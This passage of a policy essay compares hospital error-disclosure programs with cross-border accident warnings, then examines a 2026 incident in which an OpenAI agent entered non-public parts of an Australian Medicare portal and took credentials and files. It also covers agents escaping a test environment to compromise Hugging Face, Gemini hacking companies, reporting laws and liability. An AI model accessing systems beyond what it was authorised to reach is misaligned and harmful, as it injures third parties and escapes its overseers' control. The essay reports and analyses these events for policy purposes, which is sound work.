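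The model's prediction may have been too pessimistic, since the hospitals in Michigan and Massachusetts did not see a surge in claims. But their results would refute the model only if they had told patients about errors those patients would otherwise never have discovered. The Michigan figures raise doubts about whether this happened there. A hospital that starts telling such patients about errors and offering them money would normally expect to pay more claims, yet the number it paid each year fell by 40%.

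Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise concerns about whether the hospital disclosed every error. They also suggest more favorable explanations. Safety work may have prevented injuries, some patients may have wanted only honesty, and lawyers may have come to believe the hospital when it denied an error. The hospital had also stopped settling weak claims just to get rid of them. The data cannot separate these explanations, partly because the hospital did not record whether a claim began with the patient or with its own disclosure.

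Some evidence suggests that doctors are less candid when a patient is unlikely to discover an error. In a survey of surgeons and primary care physicians by Thomas Gallagher of the University of Washington, 80% said they would disclose an obvious error, such as a sponge left in the body. Only half said they would disclose an error the patient could not detect, such as an overlooked test result followed by a racing heartbeat. The cases were hypothetical, and the errors may have differed in how serious they seemed. Still, the first section's model predicts this pattern when the chance of discovery falls.

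### Why an apology alone may not help

Many legislators hoped to get the benefits of candor for less money. According to the abstract of *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, 38 states have passed apology laws, which stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. These laws don't provide compensation for patients. Their protection resembles the use immunity that American law gives people who report oil spills.

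In that study, McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found that on balance these laws increase malpractice risk. Van Horn summed up the conclusion in Claims Journal (2019) as "people sue for money." For surgeons, the laws made little difference to the chance of a claim or to the average payment. For other doctors, they raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. A likely reason for the difference is that surgical patients can often see that something has gone wrong, whereas a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may learn of it only from the apology. That patient can't quote the apology in court but can hire an expert to read the medical file.

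Unlike McMichael and colleagues, Ho and Liu found that malpractice payments were $32,342, or 13%, lower in states with apology laws, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database of malpractice payments made by doctors and other practitioners. Because it contains only cases that ended in a payment, the database cannot by itself show whether an apology prompted patients to make claims that failed. Of the two studies, only McMichael and colleagues' addresses the risk of being sued.

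Patients who receive only an apology learn that they may have a claim, but they still have to sue to recover their bills and lost wages. A full program, which also offers payment, can leave both sides better off because litigation is so wasteful. Proto reports that patients waited an average of five years for compensation and typically gave their lawyers half of it. A patient who expects to win $200,000 and keep half of it years later may reasonably accept $100,000 now. The hospital then pays half as much and avoids the cost of a trial.

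In the first section's model, the source state's reward for a warning had to come from a fund or from the victims. If lawsuits waste enough money, a hospital's reward for admitting an error can instead come from the money saved by avoiding a lawsuit.

It is not clear how much of Michigan's saving came from lower spending on lawyers. The hospital's legal expenses fell by 61%, but they had been only about an eighth of its liability costs. Lower payments to patients account for about 88% of the total reduction. Some patients may have kept as much as before because their lawyers took less. Kachalia and colleagues say that many lawyers charged by the hour once the hospital had admitted an error, which cost patients less than giving up a share of the award. But the study does not report how much patients had left after paying their lawyers.

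### Where hospitals hold back

Hospitals find it easier to disclose an event than to accept responsibility for it. Five large New York hospitals tried a program for general surgery patients. According to AHRQ, staff explained the reason for the harm in 88% of the first 125 cases and expressed sympathy in 64%, but apologized and accepted responsibility in only 13%.

Offers were also scarce. The people running the New York program judged that 30 cases had every element of a negligence claim. They considered compensation appropriate in 9 of the 30 and an offer to waive medical bills appropriate in 12. About a year later, 20 of the 125 cases had become claims or lawsuits. Substandard care had caused the harm in 11 of those 20, and the hospital had offered compensation in 3 of the 11. The hospitals feared that talking about money would encourage claims, and New York had no law to prevent an apology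 from being used in court. They also worried that negotiating with patients who had no lawyer might look coercive.

In Washington State, managers at five institutions chose which cases to put through their program for admitting errors and offering payment. Some waited for an ideal case, serious enough to justify the effort but without high stakes. A program that handles only safe cases will look successful but won't help most injured patients. Doctors also feared discipline by the state medical board. The project collected only 30 cases, too few to draw conclusions about liability.

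The worry about patients without lawyers applies strongly to a program run by COPIC, an insurer of doctors in private practice in Colorado and Nebraska. COPIC offered up to $30,000 after a bad outcome, but only to patients who had no lawyer. It excluded deaths and obvious negligence. According to Proto, about a quarter of 3,200 eligible patients received money over six years, with an average payment of $5,400. Patients who took the money kept the right to sue, which limits the potential for abuse. Seven of the roughly 800 who received money sued, as did 16 of the roughly 2,400 who received none. Both rates are under 1%, so the figures don't show that the payments prevented lawsuits.

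COPIC and Michigan also kept doctors' names out of the National Practitioner Data Bank. COPIC's patients made no formal written demand, so the insurer did not have to report the payment. Michigan usually settled in the hospital's name. This is much like channeling nuclear liability to the operator, because the institution pays and the individual can speak more freely. Kachalia and colleagues warn that doctors elsewhere may be less willing to settle without this protection. But a hospital that checks the database before hiring a doctor will not find the payment, although Michigan says it keeps full claims histories and reports them when required.

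A hospital can be honest with a patient about an error and still keep it from the public by making the patient's silence a condition of payment. AHRQ's evaluation includes a review of 124 malpractice settlements at University of Texas hospitals between 2001 and 2012, and 89% contained a nondisclosure agreement. These were ordinary settlements, because the hospitals never put the planned disclosure program into practice.

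Governments have begun to push hospitals harder to disclose errors. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write that the agency running Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, now requires hospitals to declare whether they have an evidence-based disclosure program, though a hospital can answer no. Britain and Australia have gone further and made candor with patients a legal duty. A study in Victoria, Australia, found that the duty made hospitals' responses more reliable, but that its rigid requirements were hard to apply to complicated cases. Benjamin and Gallagher, who support disclosure programs, say that few organizations have highly reliable ones and that legal mandates could lead to box-ticking.

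### How far the lesson reaches

Michigan could make its policy work because one institution employed the doctors, owned the insurer and decided what to disclose, so it both paid for early settlements and benefited from them. Community hospitals and their doctors often have different insurers, and each insurer gains if another pays. The Illinois program trained ten community hospitals, but they supplied too little data to show any effect. AHRQ's evaluators found no evidence on whether the approach works outside hospitals that insure themselves.

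Cross-border accidents usually involve divided interests of this kind. A ministry gives the warning, an operator's insurer pays most of the claims, and the treasury may pay the rest. The insurer may not want the ministry to explain the cause, and the ministry gains little from the insurer's savings. Before an accident, they would need to agree on who investigates and who can make an offer. In the Washington project, even hospitals and doctors in the same state struggled to reach such an agreement.

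A hospital also handles enough claims to learn from them. Michigan received about 100 a year before its program began, so it could see within a few years whether candor was costing too much, and one expensive case would not ruin it. A state may have one serious accident in a generation, with thousands of victims at once. Its officials have no record of their own to reassure them, and the amount they offer the first victims may determine what all the others are paid.

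Courts give patients leverage even when the patients never sue. An injured patient can refuse a low offer, sue, and force the hospital to hand over its files, so the hospital has a reason to make a reasonable offer early. Boothman said that about a quarter of the claims Michigan tried to settle still ended in litigation. A source state usually faces no such court, so an admission is less risky for it, but it can also pay nothing, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl.

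The hospital studies also measure disclosures that are slower than an alarm. In New York, half of the events reached the hospital's risk or quality department within six days and three-quarters within 18 days. After the dam failed at Baia Mare, cyanide reached Hungary in only 42 hours. A disclosure can still help a patient who needs further treatment, but the studies mostly concern what hospitals say about the cause and who should pay. At Baia Mare, concern about liability was easiest to see in what was said about those same two issues.

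Operators that deal with the same neighbors for years are better placed than states to copy the hospitals. A chemical company on the Rhine has insurance and a reputation with the waterworks downstream, and victims can sue it in court. It could promise to investigate every spill with outside experts, publish the cause, and offer compensation within a fixed time if it was at fault. To avoid the problem in New York, the promise would have to cover spills that nobody else had noticed, and someone outside the company would have to check that the company was reporting them.

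## OpenAI and Australia: a late cross-border warning in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, discovered that one of its AI agents had broken into an Australian government website two months earlier. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Australia had apparently noticed nothing, so OpenAI was in the position of a hospital that finds an error its patient doesn't know about. OpenAI took about a month to tell Australia. It warned an agency of the affected state directly, without going through the source state, the United States.

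### What the agent took

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which gives researchers aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI apologized for the breach on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much of which appears in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*. The company had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It did not intend to release this model, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it went into non-public parts of the service. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

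OpenAI also found activity at three other Australian bodies: a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The activity at the institute did not meet the company's criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access", according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

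### Not knowing and not telling

On November 23, a minister tabled in the Australian parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the chronology. The dates below are Australian, and it was still June 18 in California when the agent got in.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
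|---|---|---|
| June 19, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity team begins to deal with the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
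| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and about 30 more to tell Australia. The table gives the second delay as 29 days, while accounts that count from August 11, the date of the discovery in the United States, give 30.

A duty to report would have shortened only the second delay. The first lasted until a more serious breach in July led OpenAI to review billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. The 54-day delay therefore depended on what the company had chosen to monitor. No outsider detected the breach before OpenAI did, whereas the Forsmark nuclear plant had detected the Chernobyl accident from abroad.

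Hall reports in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that Albanese complained that OpenAI had used a generic public email address instead of an official channel for reporting cyber incidents. The documents only partly support his complaint. The inbox was for security reports, but from members of the public, and the agency's staff checked it daily. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability", much as an independent researcher might, but made clear that its own model had used the flaw. It also offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

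The message then moved slowly through the Australian government. Staff took almost 36 hours to find the email, a weekend followed, and the agency spent two more days checking that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute were told only nine days after the email arrived, about eight days after staff had opened it. This delay was on the receiving side, whereas at Baia Mare officials on the Romanian side lost hours passing the alarm to one another.

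The messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the Australian government was ready. An affected state can have its own reasons to want to control when the public learns of an incident.

### Why OpenAI waited

Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI said it had held off because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026) adds in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI promised to notify those affected immediately in future and to extend its review back to November 2025.

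The explanation is plausible, since the company was searching an enormous number of records. But the email it sent Australia after four weeks was incomplete. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the statement of September 28 listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or used the word in two senses. Either way, the gap mattered, because an agency that knows an outsider has its credentials can replace them.

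An earlier warning could not have prevented the intrusion, but it would have let Services Australia fix the weakness sooner. The agency confirmed the weakness on September 15, 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. Another intruder could have found and used it during that time, though there is no report that anyone did.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI waited because it feared liability. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer when asked whether it expected to have broken any laws. But that was in late September, after Prime Minister Albanese had promised "legal consequences", when most companies would have declined to answer, whatever their motive in August. OpenAI also made no public announcement until Albanese had spoken, which could reflect concern about a legal claim or its reputation, or a wish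 to let the Australian government go first.

OpenAI's decision to report the breach is the strongest evidence against a fear of liability. Suppose it put the chance of discovery at 10%. In the first section's model, with damages of 100 and no penalty for silence, saying nothing would have cost it 10 on average, while a warning that prevented a fifth of the harm would have cost 80. A company concerned mainly with claims would have kept quiet. OpenAI may have thought discovery more likely than that, because it was notifying dozens of other organizations about its models' behavior, and one of them could have talked. The financial stakes were also small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the incident "relatively minor", and the portal held mostly non-sensitive data.

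OpenAI probably had more to lose from damage to its reputation than from any likely legal damages. Pearlman describes an Australian government eager for investment from American AI companies, and a public in which 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A company hoping to build there had reason to fear a headline about Medicare. This, too, is an inference from OpenAI's situation, and no document shows that anyone at the company made this calculation.

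### Hugging Face, Google and Anthropic

The breach that prompted OpenAI's review became public much faster. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later, according to Smalley and Greig. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises the most powerful models.

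*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and allowed an outside investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own account in August. Outsiders have established much less about the Australian breach. Services Australia independently confirmed that the flaw existed, but the public description of what the agent read and took comes from OpenAI. The Australian government carried out a rapid review but has not released the report. Albanese suggested it was withheld for national security reasons.

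Google was slower to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months and disclosed the hacks only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies earlier.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organizations, but did not name them. At the Sydney hearing, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said Anthropic had found no unauthorized access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner".

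The differences fit the first section's model. OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach within days, after the victim had already exposed it, but took a month to report the Australian breach, which the victim had missed. Sandoz and Ciba-Geigy differed in the same way after the Rhine fire. However, the Hugging Face attack was more serious, and OpenAI did not have to search months of old records to find it. The chance of discovery is therefore only one possible reason for the difference.

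### Charges, costs and the planned law

Australia talked about prosecution from the start. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that an inquiry would examine whether the authorities could charge OpenAI. Services Australia refused to say whether it would involve the police. The usual offense of unauthorized access requires intention or knowledge, which is hard to prove when an AI agent does something nobody directed. By late September, Albanese was also praising OpenAI for being constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On November 10, a reporter asked him whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.

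Neither side appears to have said who will pay to investigate the breach and repair the portal. In its statement, OpenAI offered support for Australia's cyber defenses, which resembles an ex gratia payment in kind. Public employees did the work at Services Australia, and several other agencies took part in the review, so Australian taxpayers have presumably paid for most of the work so far.

The government plans to legislate in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI supports mandatory reporting. Proposed national rules already included reporting of "rogue" AI incidents on September 18, six days before the breach became public (cmwlsn, *AI companies would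 need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, 2026).

The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, but the one on reporting asks it only to "consider" mandatory incident reports with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offense for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

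A penalty for late notification would encourage companies to report intrusions, but the new offense would discourage them, because prosecutors would learn from a notice that there is something to investigate. Suppose a company that reports an intrusion always pays a fine, F, for failing to prevent it, while a company that hides one has a 10% chance of being exposed and paying both F and a penalty for silence. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty for silence is more than nine times F. If the law halved the fine for companies that report promptly, the penalty would only have to exceed four times F.

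The offense could also discourage companies from searching old records as OpenAI did, because a company that doesn't search finds nothing to report. Arlen and Kraakman found the same problem with strict corporate liability. Punishing careless monitoring as well as late reporting would reduce this incentive not to search, but regulators would have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable for billions of runs.

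### What companies must already report

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report incidents of this kind, according to Fischer and Presta. Once its rules are final, CIRCIA, the US law on cyberattacks, will require reports from the organization under attack, not from the developer whose model carried out the attack. The EU and three US states impose other duties.

| Law | In force | Deadline | What developers must report |
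|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Without undue delay | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same incidents as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same incidents as in California |

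The main gap is in the definitions. The EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside this list, while Herbosch considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

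California's definition is narrower in practice. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a risk the law classes as catastrophic. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the standard, which New York and Illinois largely share. A model that reads internal government files without hurting anyone would probably not meet it either.

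If the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 14 under the 72-hour rule, or August 26 under California's 15-day rule. Both dates were at least two weeks before its email. But these laws require reports to a regulator, so OpenAI could have met California's deadline by informing an office in Sacramento while Services Australia kept running a vulnerable portal.

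New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). A company that saw a 10% chance of discovery would treat that as an expected cost of $100,000, a small sum for a developer of OpenAI's size. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the EU's maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That could outweigh the cost of admitting most incidents.

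Fischer and Presta write that in Europe, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. Other developers may conclude that reporting attracts investigators. But Hugging Face had already exposed the attack, so OpenAI would not have kept regulators away by staying silent. And if the AI Office accepted vague reports, companies would have little reason to send better ones.

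### Do governments have to warn each other?

None of these laws requires one government to warn another. For a nuclear accident, the Early Notification Convention imposes that duty on the source state. The closest public agreements on AI are less specific. Under the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, parties are to exchange relevant information about risks "as appropriate", with no deadline. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a voluntary common format for reporting AI incidents.

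In autumn 2026, governments mainly took steps to control AI. On the day Albanese disclosed the breach, technology executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council about the pace of AI development. Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, did not sign. Their presidents had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment did not cover warnings about AI incidents. In a White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies promised controls and audits. Because the accord is with companies, it gives Australia no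 right to a warning from Washington.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review mention Australia's work on a broader arrangement, "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". The wording suggests that no such standards were in place in September. Common standards could also cover only what companies tell regulators, leaving each government free to decide whether to pass the information on.

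A treaty modeled on the nuclear treaty would have done little for Services Australia in August, because governments can pass on only what they know, and no federal law clearly obliged OpenAI to tell the US government. OpenAI knew which agency its model had entered and could have written to that agency on the day it recorded the breach.

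## What a warning proves when AI causes harm abroad

When OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, it told Australia that an intrusion had happened and whose software was behind it. A polluter's warning usually reveals less, because a river has a limited number of factories on its banks and chemists can compare what is in the water with what each factory uses. An AI agent can enter a computer from anywhere and leave little to show who built it, so a developer that reports an intrusion may be giving the victim much of what it needs for a legal claim.

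### Who holds the evidence

A developer's logs can show the task a user set, the steps the agent took and the commands it sent, but the victim sees only the commands that reached its own computers. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organization needs, which also makes it easier for the companies to obscure their liability. Even the company may struggle to search this evidence, as OpenAI's Sam Altman has spoken of petabytes of logs, and one petabyte would fill about 4,000 iPhones.

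A model may also pass through several companies before it causes harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available model from Meta, an American company. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can pursue the local company, but Meta's legal responsibility is unsettled. Meta might have no record of the conversation, because anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers.

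Repeating the task may not show what happened. A model's output is usually partly random, and by the time of a trial the developer may have changed the model and the victim may have repaired its website. Suppose an agent breaks into a site in one of every 1,000 attempts at a task. An expert who repeats the task 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no break-in, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A break-in during the experiment would show only that the model could have caused the original one.

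### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a company in Singapore sells a purchasing agent that runs on an American developer's model. A customer in Brazil asks the agent to compare the prices hospitals pay for surgical gloves. The agent, running on rented servers in Ireland, enters a Portuguese hospital's computers through an unpatched flaw, copies some files and deletes the operating schedule. The hospital cancels forty operations, and one patient's condition worsens during the delay. The hospital spends €60,000 to investigate and €240,000 to restore its systems and reschedule the operations. The patient's injury adds €100,000 to the losses.

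| What a victim must prove | Without the developer's notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The commands came from servers that belong to an Irish cloud company | The name of the developer and the model, and probably of the company in Singapore |
| Causation | The schedule disappeared during an intrusion, but a human criminal could have used the same flaw | Logs that match the agent's commands to the deletion |
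| Fault | Almost nothing | Usually little, apart from the date when the developer found out |
| Loss | The hospital's bills and the patient's medical records | A list of the files the agent copied |

The notice helps the hospital most in identifying which model was involved. Without it, the hospital would have to get the customer's name from the Irish cloud company, then ask that customer, the company in Singapore, which model it had used. That could require court orders in two countries, and either company might delete its records in the meantime.

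A notice does much less to prove fault. The company in Singapore may have switched off a safeguard, or the developer may have ignored earlier break-ins, and neither is likely to volunteer this. The evidence would be in internal messages. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees had complained about poor monitoring of tests months before the Hugging Face breach and were ignored by the company. A victim can request such messages only after learning which company to sue.

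The hospital can prove most of its losses without help if it keeps track of them. Stone asked how much time the Australian government's staff had spent on the Medicare breach, and nobody could say.

### Claims against a state

Portugal might first consider a claim against the United States, where the developer is based. In general, a private company's conduct counts as a state's only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels but was not responsible for everything they did, because it did not have effective control of the operations in question. By that standard, a government contract or subsidy would not make a developer's accident an act of the American state. If a US government agency had run the agent itself,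 the intrusion would probably count as state conduct even if the agent had exceeded its instructions.

A notice can help the source state. Cory Alpert, a researcher on AI and democracy, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the Medicare intrusion. Australia had weeks to work out what had happened, but he warns that in a military crisis leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an intrusion was an attack. Those leaders would be less likely to retaliate if the developer had already explained that its agent had acted without orders.

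Portugal could instead argue that the United States had not exercised due diligence in supervising the developer. The Sandoz fire offers some support for this argument because, according to the International Law Commission (2001), Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for failing to prevent the accident through adequate regulation, even though a private company owned the warehouse. A government also cannot rely on having enforced its existing laws. The *Alabama* tribunal criticized Britain for overlooking a state's obligation to amend inadequate laws.

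Under the Commission's articles on prevention, a state does not bear the risk of consequences that no properly informed observer could have foreseen. But an activity that once seemed safe can come under the articles as knowledge improves. The Commission gives the example of scientists discovering a weakness in a material that engineers have already used. A developer's notice can have the same effect. Even if the first intrusion of its kind may have been unforeseeable, a regulator that has read about it will find it harder to claim that the next one was.

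Lawyers also disagree about whether due diligence extends this far. EJIL: Talk!'s *A general obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024) discusses the claim that states owe this duty for every kind of activity on their territory. Academic projects on cyberspace have promoted the claim and influenced governments' positions, but it remains open to challenge.

The Commission's articles may not cover software, because they require the harm to come from an activity's physical quality, not from a policy decision. Portugal could answer that an agent's commands are physical signals, that no official decided to send them, and that the delay physically injured a patient. The United States could reply that the danger came from the content of the commands, whereas explosives are dangerous because of what they are made of. Portugal's argument would be stronger if an agent had opened a dam,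 and much weaker if it had only copied files. The Commission's 2006 principles on the allocation of loss have the same scope, so they would not cover the harm if the articles did not.

Even if the articles apply, Portugal still has to decide which country is the source state. The articles give priority to the state where the activity takes place, and if several states have jurisdiction, each must comply. The agent ran in Ireland, the company that sold it is in Singapore, and the model came from the United States. Each government could say that another was better placed to prevent the harm.

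If an American government agency had been running the agent, Portugal could also claim a violation of its sovereignty. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect* (2026), the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem sets out two grounds for such a claim: infringement of a state's territorial integrity, and interference with, or usurpation of, inherently governmental functions. She asks whether a state must also have intended the violation. Her example is a government's defensive AI system that mounts an operation abroad without the people who deployed it knowing.

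A notice explaining that nobody ordered the intrusion supports a defense if the rule requires intent, but it is an admission of much of the breach if the effects are enough. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes AI as reinforcing a trend toward judging states by effects, because these systems are opaque and intentions are therefore hard or impossible to establish. An effects-based rule would be easier for victims to use, but it would increase the legal risk of being candid about accidents. Governments do not agree that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes the trade-off behind this disagreement: the rule protects a state against foreign intrusions but restricts its own operations abroad.

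### Claims against the companies

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In the hospital case, the customer wanted glove prices and neither company wanted a break-in. The agent cannot supply the missing intent because it has no legal personality, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age about the similar Australian offense. A notice calling the intrusion unintended therefore helps the developer, at least the first time. If the developer keeps running the same agent, prosecutors can use the notice to show that it knew the risk, though knowing the risk is not the same as intending a break-in.

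The Act also allows victims to sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating. But they have to prove a violation, including intent, and the Act excludes claims for negligently designed software. The hospital would probably have to sue for ordinary negligence instead. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would be useful evidence of carelessness in a laboratory test, but a product that has to search the web can't be disconnected.

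In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the system did. The directive would have covered organizations as well as individuals, so the hospital could have used it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

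Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. Several members of the European Parliament think the incidents of 2026 exposed gaps. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially for the companies that develop models.

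The EU's revised law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. Claimants must prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but they don't have to show carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. National law cannot cap what a company owes.

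The directive also helps claimants with proof. Suppose the Portuguese patient sues the developer and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and it can apply several presumptions:

- If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
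- It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules that protect against this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, the patient needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

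The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it needs records to do so, which gives a careful company a reason to keep its logs. The Corfu Channel judgment had the opposite effect on governments, because it gave them a reason not to keep watch.

The hospital would get nothing under the directive for its €300,000, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If OpenAI's experimental model had broken into a European website instead of an Australian one, the company could probably have used that defense. The directive therefore gives little help with the kind of incident that made AI break-ins a political issue in 2026.

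### How presumptions reduce the gain from silence

The first section's model shows how these rules affect a developer's choice whether to warn. Damages are again 100, a warning would avoid a fifth of the harm, and there is a 30% chance that others trace the harm without a warning. Suppose a victim who has the warning wins 60% of the time. Warning then costs the developer 48 on average, which is 60% of the remaining 80. Suppose a victim who traces the harm without help wins only 20% of the time, because the developer keeps the logs, but wins 60% of the time if a court can order disclosure and presume a defect when the developer refuses.

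| Rules on proof | Cost of warning | Cost of silence | Penalty for silence that would make the costs equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presumptions | 48 | 6 | 140 |
| Disclosure and presumptions | 48 | 18 | 100 |

Without the presumptions, silence would cost the developer less than warning even if it were certain to be found out, because it would still expect to win most cases. With them, warning costs less once the chance of being found out exceeds 80%. The presumptions reduce what a developer gains by withholding evidence, but they do not make it more likely to be found out, and they cannot help a victim who never learns which company was involved.

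A developer that stays silent can also benefit from time limits on claims, though the directive restricts this benefit. The three-year period for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. But the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

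### Proposals for paying victims

Under strict liability and channeling, the hospital would not have to prove fault or decide which of three companies to sue. Tran discusses this approach, which nuclear law uses, but doubts that it transfers easily to AI. Nuclear operators are large companies that can pay, while the companies that build products on AI models are often small. Model developers may be unable to foresee how others will use their models, and the threat of liability might slow a strategically important industry. Tran describes choosing the right company to hold liable as "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible".

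One reply is to place liability on whoever runs the model and keeps the logs. For a closed model that customers use over the internet, this is usually the developer, which often also has the money to pay damages. If anyone can download the model, the operator may be a start-up that has no money and kept no logs. Those cases would need compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

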